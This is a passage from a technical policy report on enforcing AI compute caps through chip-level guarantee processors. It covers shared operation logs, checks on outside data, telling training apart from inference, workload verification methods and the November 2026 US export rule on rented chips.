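To support any of these laws, a chip would only need to produce a signed total. The regulator could then compare that total with the threshold. An error in the total would lead to a dispute about paperwork instead of halting a run.

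### How quickly chips reach the thresholds

The time a group of chips needs to reach a threshold is

time = threshold / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60% for large models. At full speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after

10²⁴ / (16 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. At 40% utilization, they would need five years.

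| Threshold | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 183 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |

An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the full-speed figures match those in the draft's notes, which assume 8-bit operations at half speed.

As the middle row shows, a developer could use sixteen H100s, a cluster just small enough to stay outside monitored facilities, to break the post-training ban in 73 days to six months. The cluster limit therefore protects the ban on large training runs much better than the ban on large modifications to existing models.

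### Why the chips need a shared log

A separate counter on each chip is not enough to enforce a cap on training compute, as with the cap on each job in the regulator's example rule. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days, but each chip would have performed only 10²⁰ operations. A limit of 10²⁰ per chip would stop that run, but it would also stop every other chip after three days of similar work.

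Regulators could ask owners to report which chips are working together, but owners could lie. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center to serve users and 20% for training, when the whole data center is working on a single training run. Another developer might describe successive parts of one run as unrelated projects.

Petrie and Aarne propose counting every operation that could have contributed to a result. A chip's count would include its own operations plus those of every chip whose data it has received, directly or through other chips.

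It might seem enough for each chip to send a running total along with its data, but this would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back:

| Event | With a single total | With a log |
|---|---|---|
| A works, then sends its result to B | A reports 2,000 | A reports {A: 2,000} |
| B works, then sends its result to A | B reports 3,000 | B reports {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
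| A adds B's report to its own record | 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} = 3,000 |

The true total is 3,000. With single totals, A counts its own 2,000 operations again when they come back in B's report. The error would grow very quickly during training because chips exchange data after every step. If two chips repeatedly added each other's totals, their counts would roughly double with each exchange.

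The log avoids this by listing each source separately. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The owner turns each accelerator off, long enough to erase its memory, and then on again.
2. The guarantee processor generates a new session ID and sets the count for that ID to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, the processor keeps the higher of the two counts.

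A source's count only ever rises, so the higher value is always the more recent.

A chip needs a new session ID each time it restarts. If a chip performed 5,000 operations, restarted, and began counting from zero under its old ID, the other chips would keep the higher value of 5,000, so its next 5,000 operations would go uncounted. With a new ID, the old session's count stays in their logs and the new session gets its own entry.

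To enforce a cap, each guarantee processor adds up the operations in its log and stops the accelerator if the total exceeds the cap. The log may lack operations from chips that have not sent data recently, but the error is small. If 10,000 H100s exchange data every five seconds, they perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations between exchanges, or 0.002% of a cap of 10²⁴ operations.

A long transfer can also make the reported count slightly too low, because the accelerator may keep working after its guarantee processor has sent the log. Petrie and Aarne would add a margin to the reported count and halt the transfer if the accelerator exceeded that margin. The overestimate would not build up, because receivers keep the highest value instead of adding successive reports together.

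### The size of the log

Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to mark the type of source. For a million sources, that is about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. They consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators usually send one another. If the log slowed the network, an intermediate device could summarize the counts for a group of chips.

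A compute cap is unusually easy to apply across a cluster because the history it needs fits in a few bytes per chip. A complete record of the work would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every operation and transfer would take about 10 KB per second for each accelerator. With 100,000 accelerators, the record would grow by 1 GB every second, too fast for each device to keep a full copy for long.

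### Data from outside

A developer could try to reset the count by saving a partly trained model, restarting the chips, and loading the model again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". A developer could also bring in results from a second cluster working on the same model.

Honest developers also need to reload saved models, for example after a hardware failure. So when data leaves a monitored cluster, the guarantee processor can attach a signed certificate containing the log. If the model returns with its certificate, the compute count continues from where it stopped. Data that arrives without a certificate needs an explanation. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to provide one.

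Both begin with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The guarantee processor computes the hash of the incoming data and logs it with the amount of data. In an audit, an inspector examines samples of the dataset, checks that people produced it, and signs its hash. Anyone can later confirm that the hash in the log matches the signed one. Checking that people produced the data will probably become harder as more of the text on the internet comes from AI.

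Alternatively, the chip can accept data only after a fixed waiting period. To establish when the period began, an auditor signs a statement that they received the data's hash on a certain date, or the developer posts the hash on a public blockchain. The auditor does not need to see the data. Nobody can compute the hash of a model's weights before training has produced them, so a hash from three months ago proves that the data is at least three months old.

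Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts each workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes a three-month delay. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would require ten restarts and take at least 30 months. However, ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays add up to 27 months. The total would be 30 months only if each run took about nine days. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, each run would take 29 days, and reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about three years.

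With 29-day runs, a developer could keep its chips in use during the delays by rotating among about four models, training one while the others waited. The delay would limit how fast any one model could grow without limiting how much training the data center could do.

Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop clusters from secretly working in parallel. The delay would badly slow ordinary training but barely affect DiLoCo, because its servers rarely exchange data.

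A service that answers users' questions can't wait many seconds for each message, so the chips would have to accept small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. With an allowance of 10 kB per second, roughly the traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for text queries, loading a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights (140 GB) would take 162 days. But if each of a thousand chips had its own allowance, they could load the model together in about four hours. The allowance therefore has to apply to the whole cluster, which the chips can enforce by adding up the unexplained data in their shared log.

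### Which operations count

The algorithm gives a total, but the total may differ from the one a law or treaty requires.

One difference concerns number formats. The MIRI draft counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It does not define equivalence, but if this is proportional to bit length, as TPP is, a 32-bit operation would count as two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation as half of one. The "whichever is higher" rule would then prevent developers from halving their totals by training in 8 bits.

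The result for a run with mixed formats depends on when the rule applies. Take a run with 7 × 10²³ 8-bit operations and 2 × 10²³ 32-bit operations:

- If the rule applies to the whole run, the actual total is 9 × 10²³ and the 16-bit equivalent is 7.5 × 10²³. The higher figure is below the cap.
- If the rule applies to each format separately, the 8-bit operations count as 7 × 10²³ and the 32-bit ones as 4 × 10²³. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁴ is above the cap.

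A treaty would have to choose one of these methods. The second is easier for a chip, which could multiply each format's count by a weight from a short table and keep a single total. The manufacturer knows which formats its chip supports, so it could build in the table and leave the weights adjustable. Erben and colleagues would count all formats equally, which would only require setting every weight to 1. The thresholds in California and New York include integer operations, so the counter would have to cover the chip's integer circuits too.

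Deciding which work counts toward a model's training compute is harder. Developers often train many trial models to choose hyperparameters, settings such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. The draft counts a large search of this kind as a training run. If a developer trained 200 trial models with 10²² FLOP each, the search would use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban before the main run began. Erben and colleagues would exclude failed experiments and discarded versions from the count.

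The shared log would not reliably apply either rule. If the trials and the main run took place on the same chips without a restart, the log would include all of them. If the developer restarted the chips after each trial, only a few settings would have to pass from one session to the next, and an engineer could write them on a piece of paper. Those settings would be too little data to exceed any plausible limit on outside data, and the chips could not detect that the trials were part of a single search.

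Synthetic data, which is training data generated by an AI model, creates the opposite problem. Suppose a developer trains one model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and uses some of its answers to train a second model, also with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the answers come with their log, the second model's total is at least 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even one sentence from the first model would add all the compute in that model's training history to the total, because the log records whether a source could have had any influence, but not how much.

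Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data and to train the model that generated it. They would include the compute a model uses to generate answers for its own reinforcement learning, since these answers depend on the model's current state. A chip might perform nearly identical operations in both cases. One of their tests for excluding an operation is whether it could have happened at any other time without affecting the training, which a chip cannot determine by monitoring a single run.

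| Work | Shared log | MIRI draft | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial models | Only if their data reaches the final model | Included, if the search is large | Excluded |
| Reusable synthetic data | Included, with the generating model's training | Not specified | Excluded |
| Answers generated for the model's own reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
| Later fine-tuning | Added to the total | Separate, lower cap | Added to the total |

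### Run boundaries and a model's history

The post-training cap depends on whether the model had already finished pre-training before the run, and whether it existed before the agreement. The chip needs both facts but cannot derive them from the weights, which are just a large set of numbers.

Even with a complete history, people could dispute whether a developer had complied. In the draft, pre-training ends when developers begin adapting the model to particular tasks or subjects, so a developer could describe later training as more pre-training to use the higher cap. The draft also applies the post-training cap to each run without saying where one run ends and the next begins. Taken literally, it would allow ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model, which together would use nine times the compute allowed for one run.

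California's definition closes this loophole by adding later training to the original total. A chip could do the same if each model carried its signed log, and a simpler rule could then replace the draft's distinction:

```
if model_has_signed_history:
    cap = TRAINING_CAP
else:
    cap = POST_TRAINING_CAP
if sum(log) > cap:
    stop()
```

A model whose training began on monitored chips would have a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for all its training. A model from elsewhere would be allowed only 10²³ FLOP of further training, and the chips would keep that lower cap in its certificate so that saving and reloading the model did not raise it. This rule would be looser than the draft in one respect, because a new model that had used 5 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training could use the same amount again for post-training.

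The rule also requires the chip to detect when someone loads an old model. An evader could disguise the model's weights as training data and claim to be training from scratch. The audit of outside data would have to prevent this. The delay would not help, since these models are already old.

A cumulative total would also work if developers stopped training in separate runs. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may move to continuous training, updating a model with no clear start or end. The chips would not need to detect where one run ends and another begins, but the total would never reset. At 40% utilization, a thousand H100s would reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and the developer could never update the model again.

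### Capping all computation or only training

Many of these difficulties arise because the caps apply only to training. A cap on all computation would avoid them. The chips would count every operation that could have influenced a result, whatever its purpose, and stop when the total reached the limit.

Such a cap would be less disruptive if the chips serving users worked in small, separate groups. A group of 72 H100s at 40% utilization would take more than 13 months to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training the model had already used half of the cap, the group could still run for more than six months. The owner could then restart the chips and reload the original model with its original log, because answering questions does not change the model's weights. But 10,000 connected chips would have to restart at least every three days, so large services would need to divide their hardware into smaller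 groups.

A cap on training alone would let those 10,000 chips serve users without interruption. The policy would have to distinguish training from inference (the use of a finished model), which requires much more than counting.

| Cap | What the policy needs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on one chip | A counter that survives power cuts | Limit with memory |
| All computation behind a result | The shared log and rules for outside data | Shared count |
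| Training only | The shared log and a trusted label for each workload | Shared count, if the label is reliable |
| Post-training | The shared log and the model's signed history | Table rule combined with a shared count |
| A hyperparameter search as one run | The purpose that connects separate trials | None that is reliable |
| A legal threshold that triggers duties | A signed total under that law's definition | Shared count, used for reporting |

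The counting doesn't need general computation because the thresholds, format weights, waiting period and data allowance are all fixed parameters. A general program might help label workloads, but it could not detect a connection between trials that is recorded only in an engineer's notes.

### Verifying declared and undeclared runs

Until chips can keep such a log, regulators have to rely on less direct evidence. Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking the compute a developer has declared and finding undeclared runs.

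A regulator can check a declared training run by comparing two estimates of its compute. The hardware estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the training time and the utilization. The model estimate is the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of training tokens and by six, the usual number of operations per weight per token. Suppose a developer reports using a thousand H100s for 700 hours at 40% utilization to train a model with 20 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens. The hardware estimate is 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model estimate is 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the report is plausible.

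However, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. That threshold could expose a developer who reported a small fraction of the true figure, but not one who exceeded a cap by 50%. Both estimates also use information from the developer, who could falsify all of it consistently.

Cloud companies' billing and performance records would provide a more independent check. They are less useful when the developer owns the data center or splits a run among several providers. European regulators would also need help from other governments, because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe.

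Regulators could look for undeclared training runs by requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, by mapping large clusters from company disclosures, satellite images and energy use, and by protecting whistleblowers. They could also use a finished model's test scores to make a rough estimate of how much compute its developer used, because performance tends to improve predictably with training compute. But better algorithms achieve the same scores with less compute, so a surprisingly capable model may have been trained efficiently, without exceeding the cap.

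Inspectors with access to a data center could use what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The owner documents what the chips did, and inspectors check the records, partly by repeating some of the work in a data center that both sides trust. The owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A thousand H100s provide 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the owner would have to account for at least two-thirds of the total. A cautious inspector would assume 100% utilization, at which the run takes 280,000 chip-hours, and require records for 87% of the total.

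This argument can fail when an owner has several sites. Ten data centers with 200,000 unexplained chip-hours apiece would each pass the inspector's stricter test, but together they would have enough for a run of nearly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, before any losses from the slow connections between them. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across all the sites an owner might be able to connect.

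Erben and colleagues think hardware monitoring could be highly effective against both false declarations and undeclared runs, but they note that the technology is not available yet and would need worldwide cooperation. The shared log would also have gaps while older chips without guarantee processors remained in use. An evader could do most of a run on those chips and finish it on monitored ones, which would record the earlier work only as a large file from outside.

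## Restrictions on the type of workload

A cap that applies only to training requires a trusted label for each job, because the chips must count training operations and ignore others. Other proposed rules depend even more on labels. A regulator might allow chips to run finished models but not train new ones, or permit training only with approved techniques. The most ambitious rule would forbid any dangerous computation.

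An AI chip performs all of this work as a long series of multiplications, additions and data transfers. A guarantee processor can observe these operations, but the workload's label may depend on something other than the operations, such as where the training data came from or what someone later does with an answer.

### Training and inference

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have chip monitoring begin by distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones. The two differ physically. During inference, data passes forward through the model and the weights stay the same. During training, the chip also works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and then changes it.

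The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, and the backward pass takes about four more. Training also needs more memory. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 GB. With Adam, a widely used training method, the chips typically store 16 bytes per weight, including records of recent changes, for a total of 1,120 GB. The network and the power supply give further clues:

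| Signal | Ordinary training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per weight per token | About 6 | About 2 |
| Memory per weight | About 16 bytes | About 2 bytes |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, after every step | Light, for text |
| Power use | Rises and falls together across many chips | Follows users' demand |

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic between servers as answering text queries, so a simple threshold could separate the two without error. But the experiment used only four chips, and the gap narrowed with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers communicate less often. An alarm could still detect DiLoCo's bursts of traffic, though a developer could compress them or spread them out.

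The other signals are also less reliable when the owner tries to disguise the workload. Filler work can smooth out the swings in power use, though it takes extra electricity and time. Some training methods update only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, so they need far less memory than ordinary training. Others estimate how to change the weights using only forward passes, which avoids the backward pass that a detector might look for.

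Comparing the operations with the amount of text seems more promising. An H100 at 40% utilization can process about 2,800 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model:

(0.4 × 990 × 10¹²) / (2 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 2,800

If the owner reports only 1,000 tokens per second, about 65% of the operations are unexplained. But the owner could attribute them to the long chains of reasoning that many current models produce and users never see. The guarantee processor can't check the number of hidden tokens by watching the text that enters and leaves.

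Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify because it combines training and inference. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to each question and a developer trains it on the best one. If the answers are equally long, generating them takes 16 × 2 = 32 operations per weight for each token position, and training on the best one takes six. Inference therefore accounts for 32 / 38, or 84%, of the computation. The developer could run the inference on chips restricted to that use and do the training on other chips.

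Even a good detector could make too many mistakes to be used to block jobs automatically. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs break the rule, and a detector classifies 99% of both legal and illegal jobs correctly. It would flag about 10 illegal jobs and 100 legal ones. Inspectors could investigate all 110, but blocking every flagged job would stop about 100 legal ones. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives as one of their design goals.

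### Approved training techniques

A fixed compute cap allows more capable models as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. By Scher and colleagues' figures, that is more than developers used for DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

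A whitelist of approved training techniques could support that restriction and help officials decide which monitored runs to approve. A developer might be free to fine-tune a model on examples written by people but need special permission for reinforcement learning. An inspector who interviewed the engineers and read their code could probably apply that rule, but it would be hard to build into a chip because the two techniques can involve the same arithmetic.

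Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, and let ∇ log p(y | x) be the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Fine-tuning on N examples moves the weights in the direction

(1/N) × Σ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning has the model write N answers, gives each a reward rᵢ, and moves the weights in the direction

(1/N) × Σ rᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

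If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the wrong answers drop out of the sum, and the rest is equivalent to fine-tuning on the correct answers, up to a constant factor. The chip performs the same calculations on the same data in both cases. The difference is that people wrote one set of answers, while the model wrote the other and a grader selected from it.

The whitelist therefore needs a trusted input about where the data came from. If the model generated its answers on monitored chips, the chips' shared log could accompany the data. If the answers came from outside those chips, an auditor would have to certify that people wrote them. Even a more powerful program on the guarantee processor could not determine the data's origin from the operations alone.

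A whitelist would also need precise boundaries. Engineers constantly adjust a model's design, the order of its training data and the size of each training step, and one such adjustment might greatly improve the results. If the list approved broad techniques, an important new algorithm might count as one already approved, but a list of exact programs would require developers to get permission for small changes, such as bug fixes.

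### The exception for commercial recommender systems

US export law already distinguishes between types of workload. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement for chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social networks use to choose what to show each person, because, according to the bureau, these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

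According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the control also covers later changes from a permitted use to a restricted one, and the threshold for significant computing power is 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s would exceed. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,700 H100s abroad, using 1,000 for recommendations and 700 for a language model. If the exempt chips don't count toward the threshold, the remaining 700 have about 11.1 million TPP and stay below it. Reassigning another 100 chips to the language model would raise that figure to about 12.7 million, above the threshold. The change might take only minutes and wouldn't require moving any hardware.

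To detect this change, a chip would have to recognize a recommender system, which was once easier. Many recommenders store huge tables of numbers describing users and products, look up a few entries for each request, and do relatively little arithmetic on them. Language models do far more multiplication for each piece of data they read. A detector could look for this difference in memory use.

But recommender systems have become more like language models. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes Meta's advertising system as a recommendation "foundation model" built on a paradigm inspired by large language models. A detector designed for older recommenders might wrongly flag such a system. If a regulator loosened the detector to allow the system, the detector might also allow some language models.

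The training data also may not reveal whether a developer is training a recommender or a language model. Some recommenders use the sequence of a person's earlier choices to predict the next one, just as a language model uses a sequence of earlier tokens to predict the next token. In both cases, the chip receives lists of numbers, and a developer could assign those numbers to words instead of products. Limiting the output to short lists of product numbers wouldn't help, because the numbers could encode a sentence.

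Distinguishing training from inference would not be enough to apply the exception, since a recommender needs both. The Bureau of Industry and Security is also concerned about running advanced models, not just training them. "Commercial" describes how the system is used, which is not visible in the operations it performs, because the same ranking model might choose products for shoppers or people for the police to watch.

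An outside body could inspect the system and issue a certificate for a specific program and set of chips. Each chip would apply a table rule, allowing recommendation work only if the certificate listed its ID and the program's fingerprint. The certificate should cover the program and its data sources instead of fixed weights, because companies often retrain recommenders to keep up with new products and tastes. Inspectors would still have to check that the company fed the program the declared kind of data.

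### Dangerous computation and Rice's theorem

A more basic problem with banning dangerous computation is that nobody has defined danger precisely enough for a program to test for it. A model that predicts how a mutation changes a virus could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. A program that finds security flaws could help a company repair its software or help a criminal break in. In both examples, the chip may perform the same operations for either use.

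Petrie and colleagues doubt that a device could check every safety rule by itself. This doubt applies especially to workload restrictions, because much of the harm depends on how people use the results after they leave the chip.

Even a precise definition would face a mathematical limit when applied to programs before they run. A program computes a function, meaning the output it gives for each input, if it finishes at all. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that if some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property.

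The proof uses an older result about whether programs finish. Suppose a perfect checker could identify every program able to output a forbidden design, and let D be one such program. To find out whether some other program Q ever finishes, build a third program:

```
def combined(input):
    run(Q)
    return D(input)
```

If Q finishes, the combined program behaves exactly like D, so the checker labels it dangerous. If Q runs forever, the combined program never outputs anything, so the checker labels it harmless. The checker would therefore reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

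Despite the theorem, a checker can correctly classify many programs if it can return "uncertain" for the rest, which a cautious policy could block. It can also check properties of a program's text, such as whether an approved body signed it. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. An H100's 80 GB of memory has a finite number of possible states, but that number is about 2 to the power of 640 billion, far too many to check.

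Recording operations as they happen also avoids much of the difficulty, because the chip only has to examine one run on one set of data. Another program can answer questions about a finite record, such as whether the recorded program changed any weights. This doesn't help with questions about the user's purpose, which isn't in the record.

Another way to avoid the theorem is to let developers combine only a small set of approved building blocks, so that a checker doesn't have to handle every possible program. For instance, it can reject a training job if the approved set contains no operation that changes weights. The disadvantage is that legitimate developers can't use the excluded operations either.

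### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne consider methods that range from basic auditing to sophisticated automatic verification. Regulators could rely on logs and audits, automatic scanning, declared compute graphs or restricted programming frameworks. Who has to make the difficult judgement depends on the method.

With logs and audits, the guarantee processor signs a record of the programs, data fingerprints and transfers, and people later use it to determine what the work was. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce 10 KB of records per second, so the records of 100,000 chips would grow by about 86 TB per day. One chip's records for 90 days would take up 78 GB, which would fit on an ordinary storage drive. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing similar records of how a model was trained, using processors that could attest to the software they ran.

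Inspectors could rerun random samples instead of checking everything. If a fraction q of the records is false and the inspectors check k random samples, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 0.32% of that total. Inspectors who reran about 920 one-minute samples would have a 95% chance of checking at least one from the hidden run. They would need to allow for rounding differences, because the same program can produce slightly different results when chips add numbers in a different order.

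This check works only if rerunning a false record exposes it. A truthful record of a forbidden technique would pass, so someone would also have to judge what the program was for. The owner must also provide the data behind the fingerprints, which could include trade secrets and users' private conversations. If the owner had deleted those conversations to protect users, the inspectors could not rerun the work.

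Automatic scanning replaces the inspector with a program on the guarantee processor. The program might examine code, memory or traffic and send out only a signed verdict. Petrie and Aarne want automated checks partly so that developers don't have to show auditors the details of their models. They would place the processor directly on the accelerator's data path, so that the checks don't depend on what the accelerator reports about its work.

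A scanner added to existing hardware would have less reliable inputs. Nvidia lets outside devices directly access an accelerator's memory, but in 2025 its confidential computing feature blocked this access. A skilled attacker might also be able to falsify readings in transit to the scanner.

Scanning also needs a general program, because regulators would have to replace the detector as developers changed their methods. That makes it harder for rival states to share control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Matching outputs are easy to get when the processors only check whether a signature is valid, but a scanner that calculates a score would need an exact specification for every rounding step. Otherwise, the outputs might differ on a borderline job and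 lock the device.

A declared compute graph is the developer's description of a job, given before the job starts. It lists the operations and shows which operations use the results of others. The guarantee processor first checks the graph against the policy, then checks that the accelerator follows the graph. To enforce an inference-only rule, it could trace every path through the graph and reject the graph if any calculation changes the stored weights. The same code would work for every graph.

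An evader could declare the weights as some other kind of data, such as the calculations about earlier text that language models keep in temporary memory. This memory can take up tens of gigabytes for a long document and legitimately changes during inference, so an evader could use it to hold a model in training. The policy might require the chip to erase the memory after each conversation, but this would inconvenience services that resume long conversations. The privacy risk is modest if the graph stays on the device, though anyone who saw it would learn how the developer designed the model.

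A restricted programming framework goes further by controlling how developers write the job. An approved compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for the chip) accepts only permitted building blocks and signs the result, and the guarantee processor checks the signature. The developer can keep the source code private if the compiler runs on a protected device. But any flaw in the compiler could provide a way around the rule, and developers can use a framework that permits arbitrary matrix multiplication and loops to write almost any AI method.

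A narrow framework could also be slow. If it made chips 10% slower, a developer would need about 11% more of them to do the same work. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. By that guess, an 11% increase would need high-level support.

| Method | Logic on the chip | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
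|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and audits | Fixed code that signs records | People must interpret the work, after it happens | High, if inspectors see the data |
| Automatic scanning | General program | Disguised workloads and false alarms | Low, if only a verdict leaves |
| Declared compute graph | Table rule that can follow paths | Misleading labels for data | Low, if the graph stays on the device |
| Restricted framework | Table rule that checks a signature | Flaws in the compiler, or building blocks that are too general | Low, if the source code stays private |

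### Simpler substitutes

Regulators could avoid judging a workload by using a proxy, a simpler rule that has roughly the same effect. For an inference-only policy, the best candidate is a list of approved models and programs:

```
on start_job(program, weights):
    if hash(program) in APPROVED_PROGRAMS
       and hash(weights) in APPROVED_MODELS:
        lock(weights)
        start()
    else:
        refuse()
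```

The chip has to check both hashes. If it checked only the weights, an owner could load an approved model, ignore it, and train a different one elsewhere in memory. Locking the weights prevents an approved program from changing them after the check. At 32 bytes per hash, a list of 10,000 models would take only 320 kB, although each compressed version of a model would need its own entry.

This proxy would stop chips from generating answers for most reinforcement learning, because each update to the model changes its hash. It would not stop an approved model from writing training data for another model or helping to design better training algorithms. That design work could undermine the draft's restrictions on research, even though the chip would only be running inference.

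Honest users would lose more, because a hospital could not run a model it had fine-tuned on its own records, and a weather service could not run a simulation, until the regulator approved the software. Developers of private models could submit only a hash of the model, but the regulator would need a reason to approve it. A signed log from monitored chips could provide one by showing that the model's training had stayed under the compute cap.

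A bandwidth limit is simpler because it needs no list, but it interferes with image generation and might not catch reinforcement learning. To restrict training techniques, a regulator could approve exact programs and require certificates for their data. Researchers would then have to wait for approval before trying a new method. That delay may be the purpose of the rule under the MIRI draft, but it would be a serious drawback under a less restrictive treaty.

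To prevent dangerous computation, a chip could require a certificate that a model had passed outside safety tests. This would block untested models, most of which might be harmless, and would not stop a tested model from doing harm the testers had not anticipated.

| Rule | Class if the chip judges the work | Possible proxy | Class of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | General program, with errors | Approved models and programs | Table rule |
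| Inference only | General program, with errors | Bandwidth limit | Fixed limit |
| Approved training techniques | None that is reliable | Approved training programs and certified data | Table rule |
| Exception for commercial recommenders | None that is reliable | Certificate for a program and a set of chips | Table rule |
| No dangerous computation | None that is reliable | Certificate that the model passed outside tests | Table rule |

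An allowance for unapproved work would make the lists less restrictive. If each H100 could perform 10²⁰ unapproved operations per month, a researcher could use one at 40% utilization for about 70 hours without approval. On a single chip, this is a limit with memory, because the chip must keep count of the unapproved operations it has performed that month. But an owner with a thousand chips could perform 10²³ unapproved operations per month and reach the draft's limit for banned training in ten months. The chips would therefore have to share a count for each job and resume it whenever a saved model was loaded back onto them.

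## Rules that depend on ownership, purpose or a safety judgement

The exception for recommender systems belongs to a rule that depends mainly on who the customer is. A chip can measure how fast it runs for a customer, but it cannot detect who owns that customer. Treaties could create similar problems, for example by allowing a training run only if officials approve it or if the model passes a safety evaluation. In such cases, someone outside the chip can make the judgement and sign a certificate recording it, so the chip only has to check the certificate.

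### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one abroad. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Before the new rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access a path of least resistance for buyers evading the controls on physical chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warned that those controls did not clearly cover rented computing power, and assessed a bill that would give BIS authority over it.

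The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, regulates the movement of chips instead of the rental contract. A company needs an export license to ship advanced chips to a data center, or to transfer them within a country, if it knows that the data center will provide covered customers with more than 12 million TPP. Covered customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes. In January 2025, that list had 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS will decide applications case by case.

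An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 757.6 H100s

A data center can therefore provide at most 757 H100s under this limit, which restricts how fast covered customers can compute but not how much they can compute over time. At 40% utilization, 757 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's threshold for banned training, in 39 days. They could match the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120B in just over six months.

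Data centers that already exceeded the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that don't will "face future export restrictions". These restrictions would apply to chips the data centers have not yet received, and the rule provides no way to switch off chips already installed.

### What a chip could check

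The rule applies to exporters and data center operators and does not require chips to enforce anything. A chip policy with the same aim would have to handle each of the rule's clauses.

Capacity is the easiest to measure. The manufacturer can record each chip's TPP, and the guarantee processors working for a customer could add up their chips' TPP in a shared count. The policy would still have to define the total. The rule's preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data center, each has about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. The policy would also need a way to count shared chips. A company that uses 2,000 H100s for 30% of each day has 31.7 million TPP while its jobs are running but averages 9.5 million over the day.

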